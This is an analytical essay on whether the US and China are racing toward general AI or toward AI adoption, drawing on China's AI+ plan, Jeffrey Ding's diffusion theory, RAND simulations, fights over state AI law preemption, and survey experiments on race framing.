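Plans for very large clusters have moved faster. In March the planners promised feasibility studies for building them, and on 29 June the State Council called for officials to "step up the construction" of such clusters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). However, some clusters may already have been under construction in March.

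### Is Beijing racing?

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks China's AI+ initiative is mostly not part of a race to general AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), he told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology that raises productivity across most sectors, as electricity did, and that AGI isn't their goal.

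Chan attributes the Chinese industry's emphasis on efficiency and use partly to policy and partly to shortages of money and chips. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or less than $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Other sources also support the economic reading. An article in American Affairs says that perhaps the most influential view in China, in both policy and practice, is that AI is something like electricity. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary on the five-year plan, calls the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese models were doing.

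Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research centre in Washington, found a different tone in the same plan. Writing in the DigiChina forum, he counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He also found military metaphors, such as storming fortified positions, and talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. He thinks the plan resembles America's because both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to accelerate its development as well as its use.

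Chorzempa and Caixin can both be right, because a government may write about AI constantly and still promise little about what AI will become. The competitive language matters more because it shows that Chinese planners see a contest with other countries, which is not clear from the Opinions alone. But a contest over technology in general does not amount to a race to general AI, and when the planners wrote about seizing an advantage in AI specifically, they meant its use in industry.

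They used their strongest language on method for chips, promising "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, advanced materials and several other technologies. The passages on AI models are milder. Chan compares the effort on chips to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He attributes its urgency to export controls, which threatened China's supplies and would have given Beijing a reason to act even if it had no interest in general AI. But if the effort succeeds, it will remove one of the two constraints that Chan says have kept Chinese developers from competing on scale.

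Some of those developers want general AI, whatever the planners prefer. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of achieving it, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has named superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the ultimate goal. Alibaba is also among the companies best placed to gain from AI+. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the state wants organisations to move their work to large domestic cloud providers such as Alibaba. Its cloud business has built clusters with Alibaba's own chips that serve more than 400 clients. A ministry that moves its files to Alibaba's cloud to adopt AI, or to prepare for it, therefore pays a company that wants superintelligence.

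Adoption could also itself be a bid for general AI. American Affairs describes a group of Chinese experts who doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. They expect more from "embodied" AI, meaning robots and self-driving cars that improve by acting in the physical world. On this view, putting robots into warehouses is frontier research, because the robots learn there. According to Chan, local governments have supported laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots, and embodied AI is a main target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

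If the embodied view is correct, China can't promote this kind of use without also promoting frontier AI. But that is a minority view for now, and China's shrinking workforce gives it ample reason to want robots anyway. Beijing's support for robots is therefore poor evidence of its long-term goals.

Alibaba and DeepSeek may be racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, with reaching general AI first as their main aim. The Chinese government's published plans don't show that it is racing too, since its numerical targets for AI+ concern use and its one clear reference to general AI has no date. Still, its clusters, chips and patient capital would help companies that are racing, even if no official shared their goal. The most reasonable reading is that AI+ is a programme to put AI to economic use that also provides a sizeable subsidy to frontier development.

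How China uses the new clusters could change that judgement. Chan's reading will look much weaker if officials give most of the machine time to a few developers for training ever larger models. It will look stronger if the clusters mainly run models for factories, hospitals and ministries, particularly if they still do so once Chinese chips are plentiful, because scarcity could no longer explain the choice.

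### A domestic reason to slow down

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks Beijing should worry about what happens if its programme works. His paper *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* first considers how it might fail. Local governments are short of money, and they tend to copy one another and compete until everyone loses, a pattern the Chinese call "involution". If the programme fails this way, China will have wasted a lot of capital and will need another way to stimulate its economy.

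Singer worries more about success. A student who enters university at 18 may find that AI has transformed the field by graduation at 22. Chinese families accept a punishing entrance exam, the gaokao, because it offers a fairly equal route to a good career, and graduates who did everything right and then found no work would be a threat to stability. The faster AI spreads, the less time the state has to create other jobs or change what universities teach. Singer expects each extra point of growth from AI to bring more disruption.

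Parts of the Chinese state share the concern. Singer reports that experts convened by a national standards body have listed falling demand for labour and emotional dependence on AI companions among the risks. In its Opinions, the State Council asked for assessments of employment risk, but it also called for faster development of companionship apps, the kind of product the experts warn people may come to depend on.

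If Singer is right, Beijing has a reason to slow down that is unrelated to the United States, though he doesn't predict that it will. In a race, a government with its own reason for caution may hold back even when its rival doesn't.

There are few signs of this so far. In November 2026, two weeks after the software plan came out, the planning agency said it would deepen AI+. The economist Zhu Keli warned in Xinhua's December report against rushing AI into schools, hospitals and public administration, but he was worried about projects that put fashionable concepts ahead of results, not about unrest.

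The government may also feel less pressure than Singer's argument suggests. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet public debate about AI in China to control rather than consent. A state that can silence complaints about lost jobs can go longer before it has to respond, but it may also learn of the anger late and then slow AI adoption abruptly.

If Beijing did slow AI down, it would probably do so through employers, for example by telling banks and state firms to keep their clerks. That would slow adoption without requiring Alibaba or DeepSeek to train smaller models, and it might even free some chips for training larger ones.

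## Does national power depend more on using AI than on building the best model?

The US and Chinese governments both expect wide use of AI to make their countries stronger. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the fullest case for that belief in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a book on past industrial revolutions. He thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to who puts it to use. If he is right, a country could lose little by letting a rival have the best model for a while.

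### How use becomes power

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In an interview with The Wire China, he described them as technologies that keep improving for a long time, have a great many uses, and bring their full benefits only after other technologies and working methods have changed to suit them.

That need for other changes delays the benefits. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric dynamo that drove the same shafts and belts. They gained little until they gave each machine its own power and rearranged the whole factory, as Ding explained in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). He told the South China Morning Post, in an interview excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), that electrification did not raise American productivity until four decades after the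 first dynamo.

A country that makes such changes sooner and in more industries can grow faster than its rivals for decades. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview by Schneider and Hauser (2023), Ding calls economic strength the most "fungible" kind of power because a government can turn it into military strength and influence.

How fast a technology spreads depends on a country's wealth, technical standards and competition between firms, but Ding puts most weight on skills. Ordinary firms need people who can fit the technology to their work. New branches of engineering help because they turn the methods of a few pioneers into standard practice that average graduates can learn. For AI, he told the bank UBS in June 2026, the key people are developers who can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's data and show how a company could use it. A country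 needs many such developers more than it needs a few geniuses.

According to the rival account, leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating a new industry, exporting its products at monopoly prices and investing the profits before others catch up. The theory implies that a lead in AI models would be very valuable.

### The historical cases

Ding credits Britain's rise between 1760 and 1840 more to cheap iron and iron machinery, which spread gradually through the whole economy, than to the cotton mills and inventors such as James Watt that usually feature in accounts of the period. France was also producing many of the big breakthroughs, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of mechanics.

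The United States took the economic lead from Britain between 1870 and 1914, although it was far behind the leading countries in science. Its best chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates. American manufacturers excelled at making interchangeable parts, so the owner of a broken rifle could replace one piece instead of the whole gun. The method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products, and universities across the country trained the mechanical engineers who ran it. Of Ding's cases, this is the most useful one for arguing for an adoption drive, because the United States pulled ahead while using ideas that other countries were at least as good at inventing.

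Japan had the opposite experience. By the 1980s it dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and its productivity was within 5 or 10 percent of America's (Ding's figure varies between interviews). Ding says Japan then stalled because its firms were slower to adopt computers. In his account, it trained too few software engineers and was relatively closed to foreign ones, while the United States recruited from around the world. He tells a similar story about the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite and by 1970 spent a larger share of its income on research than any other country, but whose planned economy was bad at getting computers into ordinary firms.

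A handful of cases can't rule out other explanations, and Ding acknowledges that fiscal and monetary policy also hurt Japan. But he has some statistical support. Research he cites found that the number of books about a technology, a rough sign that people are using it, predicted later productivity growth better than patents or research spending did.

### Why Ding expects China to struggle

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that China was far from a science and technology superpower. He sorted the indicators in international indexes into those that measure innovation, on which China ranked around tenth in the world, and those that measure diffusion, on which it ranked in the 40s. He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, a deliberately low bar. In 2020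 and 2021, China had 29 and the United States had 159.

Chinese businesses were also behind in adopting the technology that AI runs on. Ding reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that over 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. Large state-owned companies hesitated to put their data in somebody else's data centre, and internet controls cut small firms off from foreign services. Censorship adds a difficulty specific to language models, because they will write about any subject a user raises.

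China has spread some technologies very fast, such as high-speed rail and mobile payments. Ding thinks these are special cases. The state could order the railways and absorb the cost, and payment apps were cheap and faced little competition from credit cards. But each firm has to decide whether expensive factory software is worth the money, and Chinese firms have less money.

Ding is also wary of central planning for a technology that changes direction so often. A government that had planned AI training for its people a few years before ChatGPT would have prepared them for image recognition. He regards China's habit of leaving decisions to provinces as a strength, so he presumably prefers the local side of AI+ to its national targets.

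In 2026 he was still confident about the United States. He told UBS that it has "a much larger margin to fail" and that it would be very surprising if China took the lead in spreading AI. Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models, which he thinks may be the main reason Chinese developers invest so much less than American ones. But he thinks Washington is shrinking that margin by restricting foreign students and cutting support for universities and community colleges. In the South China Morning Post interview, he compared the adoption measures in Trump's AI Action Plan to treating an ankle sprain while the patient bleeds out.

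It is possible to accept Ding's theory but reject his forecast, because much of his evidence about China is now old. His point about industrial robots has aged worst. He listed them among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, China had 2,027,200 factory robots in 2024 and the United States had 393,700. The Stimson Center, which also gives priority to deployment, thinks China may already be years ahead in deploying AI, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Research summarised by Harvard's D3 Institute also describes China as putting AI into the physical economy first.

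### Less reason to rush the frontier

Ding's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025) describes the AI race as a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies over decades, with no obvious finish line. A leader can be overtaken, as Britain was, so no country wins permanently. Many people in American national security instead see a sprint to artificial general intelligence that one country will win within a few years.

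In the 2016 model of racing, the more competitors mind losing, the more reason they have to cut safety. If a government accepts Ding's argument that no country will keep all the breakthroughs to itself and that most of the benefit comes from using them, it should mind losing the race to build models much less. It can then let a rival release a stronger model first while its own developers finish their tests.

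The same government might still hurry adoption. Ding wants the United States to win the long race to adopt AI by moving faster, not by restricting access to its technology with export controls. But he also sees a reason for care, because accidents slowed the spread of nuclear power, and he told UBS that a single high-profile AI failure could set adoption back by years. RAND (2026) treats developing general AI, gaining military benefits from it and adopting it in the economy as separate races. It argues that the value of AI depends on what is left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that lost the race to build AI could still come out ahead.

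Ding's theory is about countries, though, and developers have different incentives. OpenAI could lose customers to a better model within weeks, so its managers have reason to hurry even if AI spreads through the economy as slowly as electricity did.

### If AI does the research

Unlike the steam engine, AI can help build better versions of itself, and most of Ding's critics in American national security circles start from this difference. If AI did most AI research, the country with the best models would improve them fastest. The improved models would be better researchers, so a lead of a few months would keep growing. The country could use the resulting systems to attack its rivals' computers or to overhaul its own industries. In that case, it would also win the long-run contest Ding describes, because its AI would do the work that he expects of millions of ordinary engineers.

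Ding replied in the New Bazaar interview that people will still have to monitor such systems and reorganise firms around them, which takes time. He bases this on how earlier technologies spread and doesn't claim to have settled the matter. His critics draw on what they see inside AI companies, and he wants policymakers to hear both arguments.

His reply is strongest for hospitals and factories and weaker for cyberattacks, which don't require reorganizing a workplace. It also leaves open whether the lead in models would keep growing in the meantime. Better models may also reduce the skills shortage, since AI that writes code can already do part of the work of Ding's average developer. That would give a country some reason to want stronger models even if it cared only about using AI.

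Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, builds a model of when a lead fades and when it feeds on itself. Two blocs compete, and one starts ahead. The gap in the quality of their technology, Δx, changes each year by

φ + λΔx + βΔz

Here φ is the leader's initial advantage, which fades after 3 to 24 months, and βΔz is what the leader learns from deploying AI more widely. Ding and his critics disagree mostly about whether λ is negative, so that rivals copy the leader and catch up, or positive, so that a lead in AI produces a bigger lead.

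Sytsma lets λ range from −0.3 to 0.5. Because Δx is a logarithm, a steady λ compounds quickly. If the leader's technology starts out 20 percent better and the other two terms are zero, a λ of −0.3 shrinks the lead to about 4 percent after five years. With λ at 0.5, the leader's technology is by then about nine times as good as its rival's.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for each term, and the two blocs converged in only about 20 percent. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of simulations, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responds. AI that improves itself was present in 96 percent of these extreme cases. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged, so even a three-month head start could be enough to prevent convergence.

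These percentages aren't probabilities, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from a range that is five-eighths positive. That choice alone meant most runs would diverge. The main results also assume that AI can fully replace human labour and that firms can deploy it reliably, which leaves out much of the slow reorganisation that Ding considers decisive.

Sytsma gets the top of the range by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of rivals' reach. If rivals could copy nearly all of it, automation would add almost nothing to λ, however fast the research went. The objection to Ding therefore holds only if AI speeds up research a great deal and enough of the gains stay out of rivals' reach. The historical record supports Ding on copying, but a developer that keeps its best models for internal use might be harder to copy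 than a maker of sewing machines.

The model also shows why it is dangerous for governments to believe the objection. Sytsma tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In the extreme cases, the strongest attempt to deny the leader chips and slow its growth prevented a hundredfold gap 93 percent of the time without self-improving AI, but only 12 percent of the time with it. A government that expects self-improving AI therefore has reason to act early, before it can be sure it is falling behind.

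The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a policy that may suit both sides. If automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, governments would give developers incentives to move compute and talent from that research to safety work, or to serving users and building applications. If Ding is right, a country would lose little by choosing the second option, because most of the gains come from serving users and building applications.

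### Evidence from 2026

If Ding is right, several countries should stay near the frontier, AI use should vary widely among countries for reasons unrelated to who has the best model, and large economic gains should come late. If his critics are right, the leading developers and the country that hosts them should widen their lead over everyone else as AI takes over the developers' research.

AI use varies between countries as Ding would expect. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026. That put the United States 21st in the world, although it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 percent. This does not make the Emirates the stronger power, because the share of people who use a chatbot is at best an early sign of the economy-wide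 change in Ding's theory.

AI has also spread faster than the technologies Ding uses as precedents. According to Microsoft, use rose from 16.3 to 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population in a single quarter. If it kept rising by 1.5 percentage points a quarter, it would reach half in a little over five years. Ding could answer that reorganising a company takes much longer than opening an app. In 2024, he pointed to a survey in which only 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT every day. Even so, four or five decades looks too long for the early stages of AI's spread, and may be too long for the later ones.

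The evidence on models is harder to interpret. Developers already use their own models internally to help with research, so the process that Ding's critics describe has begun. Chinese developers have nevertheless remained competitive. *China is betting on spreading AI* (Choyleva, 2026) argued in August that China was showing it could pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. A growing gap between American and Chinese models wouldn't prove the critics right, because US restrictions on China's access to chips could also explain it. Hao Chen, who co-wrote the research on China's physical economy, told Harvard Kennedy School that American policy had already slowed the leading Chinese language-model labs.

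The evidence so far favours Ding's view of how AI use spreads, but there is little evidence on whether a lead in self-improving AI would last. In Sytsma's simulations, runs with self-improving AI took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, and the early years could look much like ordinary competition. The best test would be to compare American developers with similar supplies of chips. If those that automate their research most keep increasing their lead, Ding's critics will have a much stronger case.

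### Who uses AI more?

CSIS collected several comparisons of the United States and China, and they name different leaders.

| What was counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024) | 65% | 83% |
| Survey respondents using AI (McKinsey, March 2025) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
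| The same, as a number of people (CSIS's calculation) | 57.9 million | 150.4 million |
| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

The first survey covered organisations, and a company can answer yes even if only one department uses AI. The United States was slightly ahead on the same survey's question about full implementation. Ding gives almost no weight to this kind of evidence because respondents interpret the question differently and tend to exaggerate.

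McKinsey surveyed individuals and found that about the same share used AI for work in Greater China (56 percent) and North America (57 percent). In Greater China, 25 percent said they used it regularly for work and 31 percent said they used it both for work and privately, compared with 15 and 42 percent in North America. Each region's two figures add up to its total, so the 25 and 15 percent are probably people who use AI only for work. Quoting only those two figures would make China look far ahead in using AI at work.

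Microsoft bases its figures on anonymised data from over a billion Windows devices, adjusted for other devices, rather than on self-reports, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). This method works better for the United States than for China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage of parts of China is limited, and the figures depend more on the adjustment wherever people mostly use AI on their phones. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once in the period the same as someone who uses one all day. Microsoft says in *Global AI adoption in 2025* that no single metric is perfect.

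Still, the American lead in AI use per person is large enough to remain even if the estimates are off by a good deal. China would have needed to more than double its November figure to match the U.S. rate of 31.3 percent in early 2026. China has more users because its population is much larger. That total may matter most to a developer seeking customers, but the rate is a better measure of how far AI has changed an economy.

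On the present evidence, the United States leads in everyday use per person and in the cloud services that firms need for AI, while China leads in factory automation and total users. None of these figures measures whether small and medium-sized firms have changed how they work, which matters most in Ding's theory. He suggests tracking job advertisements for machine-learning engineers in each industry and how many tokens organisations use. Tokens are a rough guide, because a badly designed agent can use millions of them and achieve little. But if analysts counted them by industry, they could at least distinguish a small manufacturer that has started to pay for AI from a student who uses a chatbot for homework.

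## Does calling adoption a race make governments drop safeguards?

When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in 2025, he argued that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. If many officials reason like this, talk of a national race could weaken safeguards even where an adoption drive brings frontier developers no extra money.

The law professor Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". A government gives up oversight to get ahead and plans to fix the resulting problems after it has won. Its rivals do the same, and everybody ends up less safe. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow firms down, and winning adds more to a country's security than lightly regulated AI takes away. He rejects all three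 premises. But he writes mainly about building powerful AI, and some of the answers change when countries compete to use it instead.

### Would the lead last?

On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri thinks money can't protect a lead because knowledge spreads too fast, through open-weight models, researchers who change jobs and ever cheaper computing.

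Those figures are nearly two years old. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the world's strongest models. A gap in months is also easier to interpret than a gap in test scores, which shrinks once both models get nearly everything right. Abiri's claim therefore holds up fairly well, although public comparisons leave out any stronger models that developers have not released.

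But a few months might be enough if AI takes over AI research, as Ding's critics expect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) treats this expectation as part of a "dominance doctrine". Whether a small lead would then last depends on how much of the gain rivals can copy, as Sytsma's simulations suggested. It also isn't clear that dropping rules would help. Chan told Congress that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. A country that already has that advantage has less reason to give up safety tests for a little more speed.

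The premise is stronger for adoption. If Ding is right, a country that spreads a technology well can stay ahead for decades. But he attributes such leads mainly to skills, and scrapping safety rules doesn't produce more engineers.

### Do rules slow firms down?

Abiri gives several examples of oversight that didn't delay new products. Britain's financial regulator ran a sandbox that cut the average time to authorise a product by 40 percent. After Congress reformed drug approval, the Food and Drug Administration's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9.

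These cases show that regulators can speed up a slow process. They don't show that firms move faster with rules than without them, because the sandbox firms were quick only compared with other regulated firms. One of Abiri's Chinese examples counts against his argument. The search company Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators completed a security assessment. This undercuts the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, but six months is a long delay in a contest where the leader is months ahead.

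He concedes that badly designed rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most. So the premise is true of only some rules, and a general appeal to beat China doesn't help identify which ones.

Rules probably matter more for adoption than for frontier development, since an unfamiliar approval process can stop a hospital from adopting AI at all. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for light rules. The institute counted over 1,000 AI-related measures pending across the United States and warned of a costly, confusing patchwork. A large developer can afford lawyers to deal with the differences, but a small firm that sells the same appointment-booking tool in 30 states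 could have to document it in 30 ways, without making any patient safer.

Urgency can also be useful. Civil servants rarely get into trouble for leaving an old purchasing process alone, and a president who says the country is in a race gives them a reason to change it. The General Services Administration added the leading chatbots to its main purchasing schedule the month after the White House published its plan, and it could do so without removing any safety tests. The usefulness of urgency is the best argument for race framing, but it supports faster procedures much more than weaker standards.

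### Does being first make a country safer?

Supporters of speed think democracies should reach general AI first so that authoritarian states cannot shape it. They add that safety research spreads to everyone while a lead in capability does not, so a country that slows down for safety loses time while its rivals share the benefit.

Abiri answers that the models spread too. If a government rushes to build a dangerous model and a rival steals or copies it, both countries have the capability without the safeguards. He expects the worst dangers to be cyberattacks and mass misinformation in the near term, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody controls. His argument is persuasive for models that a rival can easily steal. He is less convincing when he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that early regulation is worthwhile, because that treaty also binds rival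 countries, whereas a state law on chatbots doesn't bind China.

Dropping safeguards seems to bring little security gain in ordinary adoption. Installing an unreliable agent in a tax office doesn't deter adversaries, and it may give foreign hackers a new way in. *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accepts that there is a race but draws the opposite conclusion from Cruz's. It argues that America will lose if nobody uses its technology, and that people need a reason to trust AI before they use it. It therefore calls for federal standards before Congress considers overriding state laws. Race framing doesn't have to be an argument for deregulation, and it is a particularly poor one when the aim is to get a wary public to adopt a technology.

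### Who calls it a race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were among the first to treat talk of an AI race as a danger in itself. They examined the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including the incentive to cut corners. They thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

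Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the idea of a US-China race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling. An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors makes much of the case that the race narrative is mainly Western, and especially American. China's government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which the article describes as necessary for any serious state-led attempt at general AI. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that says it wants AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also says that China isn't obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence.

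This argument is right about the race to general AI but understates competition more broadly. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and a prominent Chinese computer scientist who described AI in similar terms in the *People's Daily*. Lawfare describes the Chinese state as treating AI as a strategic capability central to geopolitical competition. Ó hÉigeartaigh also allows that he could be wrong about the future. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

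People in Washington also mean different things by the race. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Both see the race as largely about adoption, at home and abroad, so their policies are the natural place to look for the effects of calling adoption a race.

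### Washington and the state AI laws

The clearest attempt to remove safeguards in the name of competition has been the campaign against state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate rejected it almost unanimously. In July, the White House told agencies in its Action Plan to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the state's rules might make it less effective.

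By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to preempt state AI laws, meaning to displace them with a federal law (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order telling his advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*).

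ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to. The same month, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a much shorter pre-emption of state laws, lasting three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

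Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that by late November EPIC, which has contested every federal move since December 2025, was arguing that no president or agency can erase a state law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) found support for heavy regulation among members of the incoming Congress, though any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

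The race argument has had about as favourable a test as it could get, with the White House and the leaders of the House behind it, and it hasn't stopped the states from legislating. It may still have had an effect that a count of passed laws would miss. For example, a governor who expects to lose federal money might drop a bill before anyone hears of it.

### Human review at the Agriculture Department

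Safeguards can also weaken because agencies adopt AI faster than they can supervise it. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop to check what the AI does was "untenable" in government. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

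Rojas blamed cuts to staff and contract support and didn't say that America had to keep up with China, so this doesn't prove that the race has made officials reckless. He wanted to give AI agents as few privileges as possible, monitor them continuously, and let them run alone only where an agency had a good risk management framework. He also "kind of" disagreed with giving AI companies free rein, and mentioned railways and nuclear energy as examples of good regulation. He brought up China and Russia as a reason for rules, which would protect against them.

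Officials elsewhere are handling the same pressure differently. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he wanted to keep humans in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models so that it can trust their output. At the Library of Congress, staff propose more AI experiments than the library can support, and the resulting queue also slows adoption.

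The Agriculture Department case is therefore evidence about agencies' capacity to oversee AI. Telling agencies to use more AI while cutting the staff who would check it weakens oversight, whether or not anyone calls the policy a race. A similar lack of capacity may explain the gaps that Brookings found in agencies' risk information for high-impact uses, although nobody has shown that either.

### What the experiments found

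Survey experiments can isolate the effect of words because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. The Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and registered its analysis in advance. Some participants read a short article urging the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. One version of the warning quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking and appealed to common humanity. A control group read no article.

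The nationalist article did little to change people's views. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only the Musk version had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 percent. Hawking's similar warning did not, so even that result may depend on details of the message. Everyone, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared different messages about a race and could not measure the effect of race framing itself.

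Politicians might respond differently from the public. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a late 2021 experiment that sent each of about 7,300 American state legislators one of six emails at random. Legislators who received a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or one about a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, were 30 percent more likely to engage than those who received basic information about the sender. Legislators in both parties engaged no more with emails about economic and geopolitical issues than with emails about ethical and social ones.

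That is mild evidence against the idea that politicians find the story of a race with China irresistible. But the researchers measured clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar, which have no consequences for a legislator, unlike a vote on a safety law. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT came out.

Larger and newer surveys don't vary the framing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries judged possible features of AI regulation. On average they preferred safety to innovation, though the result for China was not statistically significant. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most American voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes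 that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. Apparently, many Americans who see AI as a race still want safeguards.

None of these experiments tested adoption. Nobody seems to have described the same programme to one group as a race with China and to another as a way to improve hospitals, then asked both groups how much safety checking it needed.

### Framing, lobbying and ideology

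Without such an experiment, the best comparison is between the last two American presidents. Biden's officials believed in the race at least as firmly as Trump's do. Transformer cites a report that every move they made was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI. They restricted chip exports and issued an executive order with safeguards for AI. Trump's government kept the language of a race but revoked that order. It also dropped Biden's last rule on chip exports two days before the rule was due to take effect, on the grounds that it "would have stifled American innovation" (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). Both governments spoke of a race but made opposite decisions, so the framing alone can't explain the deregulation.

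The idea of the race changed from reaching general AI first to getting the world to use American technology, and one could argue that the second version favours deregulation. But the party in power, its advisers and its donors changed at the same time, and a single case isn't enough to separate their effects from the effect of the new idea.

Lobbying explains a good deal of the pressure to drop safeguards. In March 2025 Google asked the government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI complained about the burden of state rules. Two months later the House passed a moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, from government adoption to copyright. Companies have also used competition with China to argue for opposing policies. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia,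 which sells the chips, has said that America wins by sharing its technology. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) points out that Trump's order gave the industry something it badly wanted, against the wishes of most voters and nearly all of Congress.

Ideology is also a reason governments drop safeguards. R Street's case for letting firms innovate without asking permission rests on the success of the American internet industry, and it would be much the same if China had no AI companies. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model, so R1 can't have been the reason. Sacks later made what may have been a good argument, that R1 proved Trump right.

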